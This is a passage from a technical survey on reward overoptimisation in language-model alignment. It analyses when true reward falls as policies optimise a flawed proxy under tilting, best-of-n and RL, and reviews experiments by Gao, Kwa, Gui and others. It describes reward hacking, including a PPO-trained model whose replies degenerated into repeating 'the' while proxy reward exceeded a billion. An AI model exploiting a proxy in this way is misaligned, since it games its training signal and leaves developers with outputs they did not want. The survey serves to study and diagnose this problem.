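where X is the error (written e earlier). Any proxy fits this equation, because X is whatever remains after subtracting V from U. The equation becomes useful once we assume something about how the error relates to true reward. The usual assumption is independence, which means that a reply's quality gives no clue to how far the proxy misjudges it.

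Suppose V and X are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. Then m is a straight line through the origin:

m(u) = u·σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²).

If the two standard deviations are equal, the slope is ½, so replies scoring 4 have an average true reward of 2, and error accounts for the other 2 points. Tilting raises the average score to λ(σ_V² + σ_X²), and multiplying by the slope gives G(λ) = λσ_V². The error therefore doesn't change the true reward at a given λ, but it does increase the KL divergence, which is ½λ²(σ_V² + σ_X²).

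### Error that keeps m rising

If the error's density is log-concave, meaning that the slope of its logarithm never increases, then m never falls. *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014) lists the normal, uniform, logistic and Laplace (double exponential) distributions as examples. Log-concave densities have tails no heavier than an exponential, which excludes Student's t and the lognormal.

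Bayes' rule shows why log-concavity matters. Among replies scoring u, the density of true reward at v is proportional to p_V(v)·p_X(u − v), because an error of u − v must make up the difference. Moving to a higher score u + d multiplies this density by

p_X(u + d − v) / p_X(u − v).

If the error is log-concave, this ratio never falls as v rises. A better reply needs a smaller error to reach the same score, and log p_X(x + d) − log p_X(x) never increases with x. A higher score therefore shifts probability towards better replies, and m rises or stays level.

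Bradley Efron proved a result of this kind in 1965 for sums of independent log-concave variables. In *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²*, Saumard and Wellner (2017) note that the argument requires only the error to be log-concave, so V can have any distribution. Conversely, Gui and colleagues prove that for any error density that is positive everywhere and reasonably smooth but not log-concave, there is a true reward, taking only two values, that makes m fall somewhere.

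### Error with heavier tails

An extreme score can come from an excellent reply or a very large error. Each extra point of true reward reduces the error needed to reach that score by one point. This makes the score more likely, by an amount that depends on how steeply the error's density falls at errors of that size.

Gui and colleagues use this to find the limit of m at very high scores when V is bounded. Let s be the slope of −log p_X(x) as x grows.

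| Error | Limit of s | Limit of m(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | the highest possible true reward |
| Laplace with scale b | 1/b | E₀[V·e^(V/b)] / E₀[e^(V/b)] |
| Student's t | 0 | the base average, E₀[V] |

If the proxy error is normal, only the best replies can plausibly explain an extremely high score. If it follows a Student's t distribution, a slightly larger error is almost as probable, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality. Expected true reward m(u) then rises through the ordinary range of scores and falls back toward E₀[V] at higher ones. The gap m(u) − E₀[V] shrinks roughly like (ν + 1)·Var₀(V)/u, where ν is the degrees of freedom.

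True reward may not start to fall until optimization is strong. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 512 draws. When the errors followed a t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, true reward clearly fell at all six of the correlations between proxy and true reward that they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although by the theorem it must eventually return to the base average.

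### Selecting replies above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result when V has no upper limit. They model optimisation as keeping only the replies that score at least t and ask what happens to average true reward, E₀[V | U ≥ t], as t grows. It returns to E₀[V] if X is independent of V and three conditions hold:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X₁ > x) tends to 2 for two independent errors. A very large total then almost always comes from one very large error.
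- The tail of V is much lighter than that of X, in the sense that t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

The proof divides the replies above the threshold t by their true reward V. Replies with very low V are too rare to matter, and they need a larger error X than the others to pass. Replies in which V and X are both fairly large are rare because X is subexponential, and replies in which V alone nearly reaches t are rare because V has the lighter tail. The remaining replies have ordinary V and an error of about t. The tail of X is so flat there that an error of t is almost as likely as one of t − 1, so good replies are barely more likely than bad ones to pass the threshold.

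A companion theorem covers light-tailed error. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0 and V has no upper limit, average true reward above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. Each extra point of error becomes so unlikely that replies with higher V eventually make up nearly all of those above the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. True reward rose steadily when the error was normal. When the error was lognormal or Student's t, true reward peaked between about 100 and 1,000 draws and then declined in five of the six combinations they tried.

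### Why independent error can't make a tilted policy worse

It would be natural to expect the same decline under exponential tilting, since m falls in these cases. It doesn't happen. Suppose X is independent of V under the base policy and Z(λ) is finite. Because e^(λU) = e^(λV)·e^(λX), the joint density of V and X under the tilted policy is

p_λ(v, x) = [p_V(v)e^(λv)/E₀[e^(λV)]] · [p_X(x)e^(λx)/E₀[e^(λX)]].

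The density is a product, so V and X are still independent, and the tilt has acted on each of them separately. Expected true reward is

G(λ) = E₀[V·e^(λV)] / E₀[e^(λV)],  with slope G′(λ) = Var_λ(V).

A variance is never negative, so **the gold curve of an ideal tilted policy never falls if the error is independent of true reward**. The error distribution doesn't appear in the formula, which is why the gap between tilting by the proxy and tilting by true reward was zero earlier.

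The result depends on the exponential weight, because exponentials are the only smooth positive weights that turn a sum into a product. Selecting replies that score at least t instead makes V and the error negatively related, because a reply with a large error can reach t without a high V.

G still never falls when the proxy is on a different scale from true reward. If U = g(V) + X for a non-decreasing function g, the tilt weights V by e^(λg(V)), which favours higher values of V or leaves their weights equal. With Laplace error of scale b, the tilted policy exists only for λ < 1/b, and as λ approaches 1/b, G(λ) rises towards the value at which m levels off in the table above.

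### A regression that dips while the gold curve rises

Let V be standard normal. Let the proxy's error be normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of replies and 3 for the other 1%, regardless of how good the reply is.

At modest scores, nearly all replies come from the accurate group, and m(u) is about 0.8u. m peaks at 2.32 near u = 3.35. Beyond that, the wild group makes up a growing share of replies, and m drops to 1.82 at u = 4 and 0.65 at u = 5. It reaches a low of 0.58 near u = 5.5, then rises slowly along the line u/10.

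The gold curve is G(λ) = λ, so it crosses each height once. The variation-diminishing bound would allow three crossings at some heights, since m crosses those heights three times.

| λ, which equals G(λ) | Expected proxy reward | Share of replies with wild error | KL (nats) | KL from tilting V alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 14% | 1.05 | 0.32 |
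| 1 | 5.15 | 45% | 3.94 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 12.35 | 94% | 12.1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 20.0 | over 99.9% | 24.6 | 2.00 |

As λ increases, the tilted policy's replies shift from scores below the dip to scores above it, with few in between. At λ = 1, 55% of its replies have scores centred on 1.25 and the rest have scores centred on 10, and m is about 1 at both scores. As λ increases further, both centres move up.

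The last two columns show how much of the policy's KL divergence comes from true reward and how much from error. These two parts add up to the total when V and X are independent. At λ = 1.3, true reward accounts for 0.85 nats and error for 11.3. The gold curve therefore nearly flattens when plotted against KL divergence. It reaches 0.8 after about one nat and takes another 11 to reach 1.3. A researcher with noisy measurements could easily mistake this for a plateau in m.

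Selecting by threshold gives a very different curve from tilting. Average true reward among replies scoring at least t rises to 2.05 at t ≈ 2.65, then falls to 0.66 at t = 5. Best-of-n follows the same pattern, with expected true reward of about 1.9 at n = 100, 1.3 at n = 1,000 and 0.8 at n = 10,000. Whether tilting or a threshold gives more true reward depends on the KL divergence. At about 4.5 nats, the KL divergence for a threshold of 2.65, tilting gives only 1.02, compared with 2.05 for the threshold. At 7.5 nats, the KL divergence for a threshold of 5, tilting gives 1.12, compared with 0.66 for the threshold.

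The error in this example is light-tailed, so the companion theorem applies and true reward above the threshold eventually grows without bound. The theorem describes only the limit, so it doesn't rule out a large fall before that.

### KL penalties and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues (2024) extend the contrast between light and heavy tails to training with a KL penalty. Their light-tailed theorem states that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V is unbounded, then expected true reward under the ideal policy goes to infinity as β shrinks to 0. The printed proof is circular because its last step assumes that half of the quantity in question is already infinite. Separate tilting proves the theorem directly, since tilting V by itself pushes its average towards the top of its range. It also shows that true reward never falls as β shrinks.

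The theorem requires error tails lighter than every exponential. The paper's definition of light-tailed includes exponential error, but with such error no tilted policy exists once β is small enough.

If the independent error is heavy-tailed, so is the proxy, and no tilted policy exists at any positive λ. The description of separate tilting therefore doesn't apply, but the policies described earlier, which very occasionally give a reply with an enormous score, still exist. A further theorem in the paper shows that when V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence must have almost the same expected true reward as the base policy, because even tilting by V itself would raise it very little. These policies can therefore have arbitrarily high proxy reward while true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops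 being a good one when people make it a target.

They concede that these policies are only some of the many that score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Their demonstration used PPO on a one-billion-parameter model. A reward model served as the true reward, and the proxy added to its score a heavy-tailed bonus based on how many times "the" appeared. Midway through training, the replies were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion, even though the training software adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target.

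One remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a reply's probability more severely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps expected proxy reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed scores. But the best policy under such a penalty is no longer an exponential tilt, so independence alone doesn't guarantee a rising gold curve.

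### What a ceiling on the scores does

Another remedy is to cap the proxy, replacing U with the smaller of U and some ceiling C. Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A ceiling ensures that a tilted policy exists at every λ, but it also makes the proxy's error depend on true reward. Once a reply reaches the ceiling, extra true reward doesn't raise its score, so the capped proxy underrates the best replies most.

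As λ grows, the gold curve approaches the average true reward of the replies at the ceiling,

E₀[V | U ≥ C],

which is the quantity in the threshold theorems. With independent subexponential error and a high ceiling, this is close to the base average. True reward rises at first, because the capped proxy still has a positive base covariance with V, and then loses nearly all of the gain.

In the mixture example with a ceiling at 5, the gold curve peaks at about 1.24 near λ = 1.6, then falls to 0.66. If the ceiling is lowered to 2.65, the curve rises throughout, towards 2.05. A ceiling prevents the fall only if it is low enough to exclude the scores at which the wild errors dominate.

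For a real language model, a proxy that is effectively heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense behaves like a capped one. The ideal policy exists at every β, but it may concentrate on a few replies with huge proxy errors.

Capping can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward, profit, is heavy-tailed. If a developer clips the agent's reward, it has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

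### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The roughly normal scores mentioned earlier were Starling's scores on text written by a chat model. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, Pythia's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were somewhat heavier-tailed than normal and therefore inconclusive. The researchers gave more weight to the results on the chat model's text because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

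Random samples give little information about the far tail, so the paper also reports an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best sequence found scored 2.24, while the chat model's replies averaged 0.33. The chat model would produce that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy and would earn only about 0.02 more proxy reward. For normally distributed scores, tilting to the same KL divergence would raise the average by more than five standard deviations. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous scores at a small KL divergence that the heavy-tailed theorem needs, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

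These tests measure the tail of U, but the theorems concern the tail of X. Kwa and colleagues note that U could in principle be light-tailed while V and X are both heavy-tailed, if their extremes cancel. This can't happen when V and X are independent, because Z(λ) is then the product of E₀[e^(λV)] and E₀[e^(λX)], which is finite only if both factors are.

Some newer work uses "heavy tail" differently. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and fits a tail to each prompt separately. In that paper, a heavy tail means that many replies score close to the maximum.

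### Error that depends on true reward

Putting U = V + X into the covariance formula for the slope gives

G′(λ) = Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X).

True reward falls only when its covariance with the error, among the replies that the policy currently gives, is negative and larger in size than the variance of V. In the example with ordinary replies, good replies and exploits, the error is 3 for exploits and 0 for everything else. At λ = 5 the variance is 0.45 and the covariance is −0.63, which gives the slope of −0.17 found earlier.

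The error doesn't have to favour bad replies on average. Suppose half of the base policy's replies are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = 0. The error is normal with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 for good replies and 2 for bad ones. Tilting multiplies the weight of a group by e^(λV + λ²σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of its error, so the log odds of a good reply are

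λ − 1.5λ².

The share of good replies rises from 50% to 54% at λ = ⅓, returns to 50% at λ = ⅔, then falls to 38% at λ = 1 and 2% at λ = 2. The proxy's scores are correct on average for both groups, but they vary more for bad replies, so bad replies get more of the very high scores. The effect of this wider spread grows with λ², while the effect of true reward grows only with λ.

Gui and colleagues prove the counterpart for best-of-n. When the error is normal and its spread depends on V, expected true reward approaches the value of V with the widest error as n grows, and that value may be the worst one. In one simulated case where true reward fell, the proxy's rank accuracy was still 83%.

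A counterexample in Kwa and colleagues' paper is also of this type. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages to zero at every V, yet mean true reward above a threshold doesn't grow without limit as the threshold rises. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because very high scores come almost entirely from replies with V between −1 and 1, and with normal error those replies concentrate near V = 1. Under tilting, true reward rises to 0.46 near λ = 0.8, falls to 0.43 near λ = 1.4 and then rises towards 1.

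### Are real errors independent?

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that reward models probably violate it. A proxy usually works on the kinds of reply its designers had in mind and fails on unusual ones, which may also be worse. In the PPO experiment, a reader could infer little about a reply's quality from a few extra uses of "the", but a reply made up mostly of that word is certainly bad.

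The independence result is therefore useful mainly for diagnosis and gives little assurance of safety. If the true reward of an ideally tilted policy falls on some prompt, the proxy's error on that prompt depends on true reward, however light or heavy the error's tails are.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that dependent error is the likely cause of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed and light-tailed independent error should be harmless. They allow that better searches might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier study might have had them. For best-of-n, light-tailed independent error could also be the cause, since it produces a large fall in the mixture example. The result for tilted policies doesn't settle the cause in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs either, because most of those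 runs had no KL penalty.

A stricter test, which also works for best-of-n, is whether the error is independent of true reward V. If it is, a reply with higher V has a better chance of beating any given proxy score. Any method that favours higher proxy scores U, whether by tilting, a threshold or best-of-n, then weights replies by a w(U) whose average never falls as V rises, so Cov₀(V, w) can't be negative. Average true reward may fall from its peak, but it can't drop below the base policy's average.

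Some real reward models fail this test. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a reward model with one of five tasks, using public sets of 32 replies per prompt. In six pairings, all on the same programming benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of replies was less often correct than the average reply. Going from one draw to best-of-32 lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Apart from sampling noise, error unrelated to correctness couldn't cause losses like these. Starling-7B is apparently the model whose scores looked normally distributed in Kwa and colleagues' tests, so a light upper tail didn't prevent the loss.

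## What do measured gold curves show?

Most measured gold curves come from best-of-n. It is much cheaper than training and always keeps the base policy's regression. Convert the scores to percentiles, so that u runs from 0 to 1, and write B(n) for the expected true reward of best-of-n. Gui and colleagues show that one more draw changes it by

B(n+1) − B(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u)·m′(u) du.

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so whether a best-of-n curve rises or falls at n depends mostly on whether the regression m rises or falls near the top 1/n of replies. If a curve turns down around n = 100, m is probably falling somewhere around the top 1%. Gui and colleagues also prove that the curve never has more turning points than m, so a best-of-n curve can't fall if m never does.

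Replies in a top fraction much smaller than 1/n have little effect on the best-of-n curve B(n). Changing m among the top fraction δ of replies changes B(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the range of true reward. At n = 1,000, changing m for the top one in 100,000 replies moves the curve by at most 1% of that range. If scores are normally distributed, a policy tilted to about 9 nats draws half its replies from that top one in 100,000.

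### The first systematic curves

The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models throughout. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters and answered a broad range of written instructions. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of the policy's replies and always marked the one with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The design leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people actually want.

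Gold reward rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and their curves bent downwards less. More training pairs also helped, but below about 2,000 pairs the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same pairs four times made no difference, but using four times as many pairs helped substantially. The best-of-n formula, chosen using runs up to n = 1,000, extrapolated successfully to n = 60,000.

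For best-of-n, the fall means that m, averaged over prompts at each percentile, decreases near the top. The proxy might fail there because its training data includes few such replies. The 90,000 training pairs contain 180,000 replies, and only about 180 of those would rank in the top thousandth for their prompt.

Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation. Independent normal error would make m a rising straight line, so it can't account for the fall. They attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. A pattern the proxy has learned, such as longer answers being better, no longer holds for those replies.

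The researchers also compared two policy sizes with the same proxy size. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its curve peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. They had expected the peaks to differ. For best-of-n, KL divergence depends only on n, so the result suggests that m started to fall at about the same percentile of each policy's replies, even though the larger policy's replies were better.

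Single prompts look much less orderly than the averages. When one riddle asked what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-n with n = 10 chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it chose a reply about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and with n = 30,000 it chose one about a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). These are single draws, so they don't give the riddle's own gold curve.

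### Small proxies on AlpacaFarm

Khalaf and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In the synthetic one, described earlier, they set the regression by hand, and the gold curve rose and then fell. In the other, the replies were summaries of a Reddit post asking for dating advice. The researchers kept a reward model's scores as the true reward and altered the proxy so that, among the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of replies, better ones scored lower.

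The reply at the threshold then has the highest proxy score, and it is still better than 80% to 95% of the base policy's replies. The design therefore fixes both a floor and a peak for true reward.

The second experiment used trained proxies. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had produced 12,600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing such methods. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, either with correct labels or with 25% label noise. They repeated each combination with four random seeds, for a total of 32 proxies, and used each proxy to score all the replies to 800 prompts.

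The results varied a good deal:

- True reward rose and then fell in some runs with correct labels, and the paper points to those with 10,000 and 20,000 pairs. The pattern was stronger with label noise and clearer with less training data.
- In some runs true reward fell from the start, so the best policy was the base policy itself.
- In some noisy runs with 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, true reward fell or stayed flat up to moderate n and then rose suddenly.

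A gold curve that rises and then falls has the same interpretation here as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The immediate declines are stranger. Going from one draw to two changes average true reward by half the average difference in true reward between the higher-scoring and the lower-scoring reply. True reward can therefore fall at this step only if the higher-scoring of two random replies is worse on average, yet the proxies had been trained to pick the better of two such replies. A proxy whose gold curve falls immediately has failed at ordinary comparisons, so the curve is weak evidence about rare exploits.

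Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with a large training set, errors may appear early, so true reward declines immediately. It isn't clear why more data would make a proxy worse at the task it was trained on. Poor training of very small models seems at least as likely an explanation.

If the late recoveries are real, m falls and then rises again among the highest-scoring replies, a possibility the researchers leave to future work. But small late movements could also be noise. When n is close to 12,600, each estimate depends on about one top reply per prompt, or 800 replies in all. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each prompt's average, the standard error is about 0.035.

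A smaller experiment held the base policy fixed and changed the quality of the proxy. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) sampled a one-billion-parameter model's replies to adversarial prompts and used a language model to judge their true quality. They selected replies with soft best-of-n, using either a strong or a weak reward model. With the weak one, performance fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the loss. The contrast between the two reward models supports the idea that the fall comes from the regression of true reward on proxy score, which depends on the proxy, and isn't an unavoidable effect of drawing many samples.

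### How the peak grows with preference data

Aouad and colleagues asked how much true reward a given amount of preference data can buy. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different replies are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. If a share p of all replies suits any given prompt, the gain in true reward over the base policy is at most

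σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL term is the square-root limit given earlier for normal rewards. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, about 2pM of which suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about replies outside the comparisons, so no policy's expected reward can exceed the expected maximum of roughly 2pM draws from a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit.

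The model explains why the gain stops growing, but not why a gold curve would fall. It sets each reply's proxy score to the reply's expected gold reward given the data, so the policy's expected gold reward always equals its expected proxy reward. That reward can only level off, because eventually no replies with higher expected gold reward are left. A gold curve can fall only if the proxy overrates some of its top-scoring replies.

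A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on replies from a 4-billion-parameter chat model. The number of training comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, with 300 per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Aouad and colleagues then drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and computed best-of-n and exponential tilting on these pools. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across all optimisation strengths.

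The form a + b·f(M) was fitted to these peaks for four choices of f. The table gives the share of variance each fit explains (R²) for tilted policies.

| Proxy | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | correct | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | correct | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

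With noisy labels, about a third of the comparisons were labeled incorrectly. The fits for best-of-n were almost the same as those for tilting.

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than M or √M. The evidence that it grows as √(log M) rather than log M is weaker, because between M = 600 and M = 300,000, √(log M) departs from a straight line in log M by only about 4% of its range. The fit also includes a free constant a, which the theory doesn't have, so it tests the shape of the growth but not its size.

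Two features of the design make the law hard to interpret. First, none of the replies in the test pools had appeared in a comparison, so the theory, read literally, implies that the proxies should have gained nothing. Aouad and colleagues reasonably treat p as a rough measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts, but they have no independent estimate of it. Second, training made one pass through the data in batches of 600 comparisons, so the proxy received one update with the smallest dataset and 500 with the largest. The growth with M therefore mixes the effect of more data with that of more training.

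Aouad and colleagues report only the peak heights of the tilted curves, and they plot complete curves only for best-of-n. The end points of the tilted curves still follow from the method. As λ grows without limit, tilting on a finite pool selects the top-scoring reply, and so does best-of-n when n equals the pool size of 8,192. For each proxy, the tilted curve and the best-of-n curve must therefore end at the same height, apart from ties. If a tilted curve peaks above that height, it must then fall by the difference.

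A measured curve may also be highest at the end of its range, without ever turning down. A pool of 8,192 replies can't take a tilted policy past 9 nats, while log M reaches 12.6 for the largest dataset. If p isn't too small, gold reward under the best-trained proxies might keep rising past the pool's limit.

### Measurements of the regression itself

Very few studies plot true reward directly against proxy score. Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against proxy reward, but each point is an average over a whole policy. For a tilted policy, such a plot shows G(λ) against E_λ[U], which smooths m over all the scores the policy produces. Best-of-n with a large n has a narrower spread of scores, so its plot is closer to m.

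Gui and colleagues made the clearest direct measurement. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, ranked the answers to each problem by proxy score and averaged correctness at each rank. Four reward models scored the same answers, with or without the question. The scores change while the base policy and the true reward stay the same, so the comparison isolates the regression.

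With the question, none of the curves fell by a statistically clear amount. One reward model, called Tulu, behaved very differently when it saw the answer alone:

| Input to the reward model | Best n | Correctness in the top-ranked 1%, compared with average | Change from the best n to n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 64 | 5.4 points higher | no clear fall |
| Answer only | 4 | 3.1 points lower | 6.0 points lower |

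The fall of 6.0 points has a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8. Expected true reward at the highest proxy scores dropped below the average, and the gold curve turned down, as the theory requires.

The missing question was only part of the cause. The original failure also seems to have depended on the unfamiliar format. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual question-and-answer layout but hid the question's content, the best n was 96 and the fall shrank to 0.8 points, which could be chance. On easier school-level problems, removing the question caused no clear fall.

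The same researchers' survey of 65 pairings of reward models and tasks found that gold curves fell only in code generation. But the survey used 32 replies per prompt, so its curves reach no further than about the top 3% of replies by proxy score, while Gao and colleagues' curves extend to the top one in 60,000.

Only a few studies of this kind have used human ratings as the true reward. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. The proxy was either one person's ratings or a GPT-4o judge's scores, and the true reward was the average of the other ratings. They computed exact tilts of each set of texts and estimated the regression in three ways: averaging within bins, fitting a smooth curve and fitting a curve that can't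 fall.

These gold curves stop at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, which by the square-root law moves the average proxy score by only about 0.45 standard deviations. Over this range, the initial slope and a correction for curvature predicted gains on new texts about as well as the full estimated regressions did. The results are therefore good evidence about mild optimisation but no evidence about what happens near a peak.

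Most of the experiments also tilted a whole collection of texts at once. Choi and colleagues note that this can change how often each prompt appears. Some of the gain may therefore not be available to a language model.

### Do trained policies behave like tilted ones?

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs did not follow the tilted path. The tilted policy earns the most proxy reward possible at any given KL divergence, so a method that earns less proxy reward than best-of-n at the same KL divergence can't be close to it. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve gold reward and to overoptimise. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

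The researchers attribute this to policy changes that affect neither reward but still add KL divergence. In terms of level sets, the policy drifts among replies with the same proxy score. PPO and GRPO also fell short of the tilted policy in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' comparison, so the problem isn't confined to runs without a penalty.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence makes reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike. But reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward later peaked higher.

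If both methods kept the same regression, only the spread of scores could produce this difference. When m bends downwards, a policy with a narrower spread generally gets more true reward at the same average score. So reinforcement learning would have had to start with a wider spread than best-of-n and end with a narrower one. Otherwise, training must have changed which replies the policy gave at each score. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

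#### What the KL penalty did

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, as one would expect if it brought the policy closer to the tilted one, but it did not measurably improve gold reward. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

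This is surprising if all the runs share one regression. Where m rises, a policy with more proxy reward should usually have more true reward. Either the extra proxy reward came from scores at which m was flat or falling, or the penalised policies gave worse replies at the same scores. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update, which slowed the growth of KL divergence even when the explicit penalty was zero.

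Choi and colleagues compared a trained policy with the ideal tilted policy more directly. They trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used a fixed reward model to stand in for people. Over three random seeds, the gain was about half of what the tilted policy would achieve at the same KL divergence. Because gains near the base policy grow with the square root of KL divergence, a tilted policy would need only about a quarter of the KL divergence to achieve the same gain.

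#### Direct alignment

A policy π trained with DPO is exactly the base policy π₀ tilted at strength 1/β by the proxy reward β·log(π/π₀). This holds for any policy that gives some probability to every reply the base policy can give, so it isn't evidence that training worked well. It matters more that different runs generally have different proxies. Each run ends with its own implicit reward and therefore its own regression.

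In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. They measured win rates against summaries written by people, with GPT-4 as the judge.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At the same values of β, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and overoptimised almost immediately. The largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. With weak penalties, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data.

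With a fixed proxy, a tilted policy would have one gold curve, and changing β would only move the policy along it. The points in these experiments come from different implicit rewards, so a curve joining them is a useful record of training but doesn't show the shape of any one regression. Gold reward could have fallen because the implicit reward got worse as β shrank, even if m would never have fallen for a fixed proxy.

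Preference data also do not fully determine the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible replies and two comparisons, in which the first and second replies each beat the other once. A policy that splits evenly between those two replies minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third, which appears in neither comparison. In a small simulated task, all three training methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while the sequences in the preference pairs became less likely.

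The implicit reward's accuracy at ranking preference pairs also didn't show which policies were better. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the relation was weak and disappeared among models of the same size. Reply length explained more of the change in probabilities for weaker models, which suggests that their implicit rewards relied more on simple features. Correcting for length changed the curve, but it still fell.

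A policy that fails to reach the tilted policy can sometimes end with higher true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates an exact example with five possible outputs and a base true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare outputs that have low true reward. Tilting towards this proxy first raises true reward to 0.67, but stronger optimisation lowers it to 0.40. Best-of-n reaches 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. A more restricted family of policies, with one bounded parameter, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate on the two bad outputs.

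The restriction gives no such protection when the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common. With a proxy like this, tilting and best-of-n both lower true reward from the start, and the restricted family's true reward can fall to 0.04 while its proxy reward reaches 0.87. The limits of a trained network could likewise keep a fall in the regression from appearing in the gold curve or let it appear in full, depending on which replies the proxy overrates and how easily training can make them more common.

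## Can labelled samples locate the peak or repair the proxy?

A developer would like to know where true reward will peak before training any policy. The formula for G(λ) makes such a forecast possible from base-policy replies alone. Draw N replies to one prompt, score each with the proxy, find out its true reward, and average the true rewards with weights that copy the tilt:

Ĝ(λ) = Σ w_i V_i, with w_i = e^(λU_i) / Σ_j e^(λU_j).

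Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. The sum in the denominator replaces Z(λ), so Z(λ) doesn't have to be known. One labelled sample yields the whole curve, since changing λ changes only the weights. With many prompts, each prompt has its own normalising total, so the forecast is the average of the per-prompt estimates.

### How far the forecast reaches

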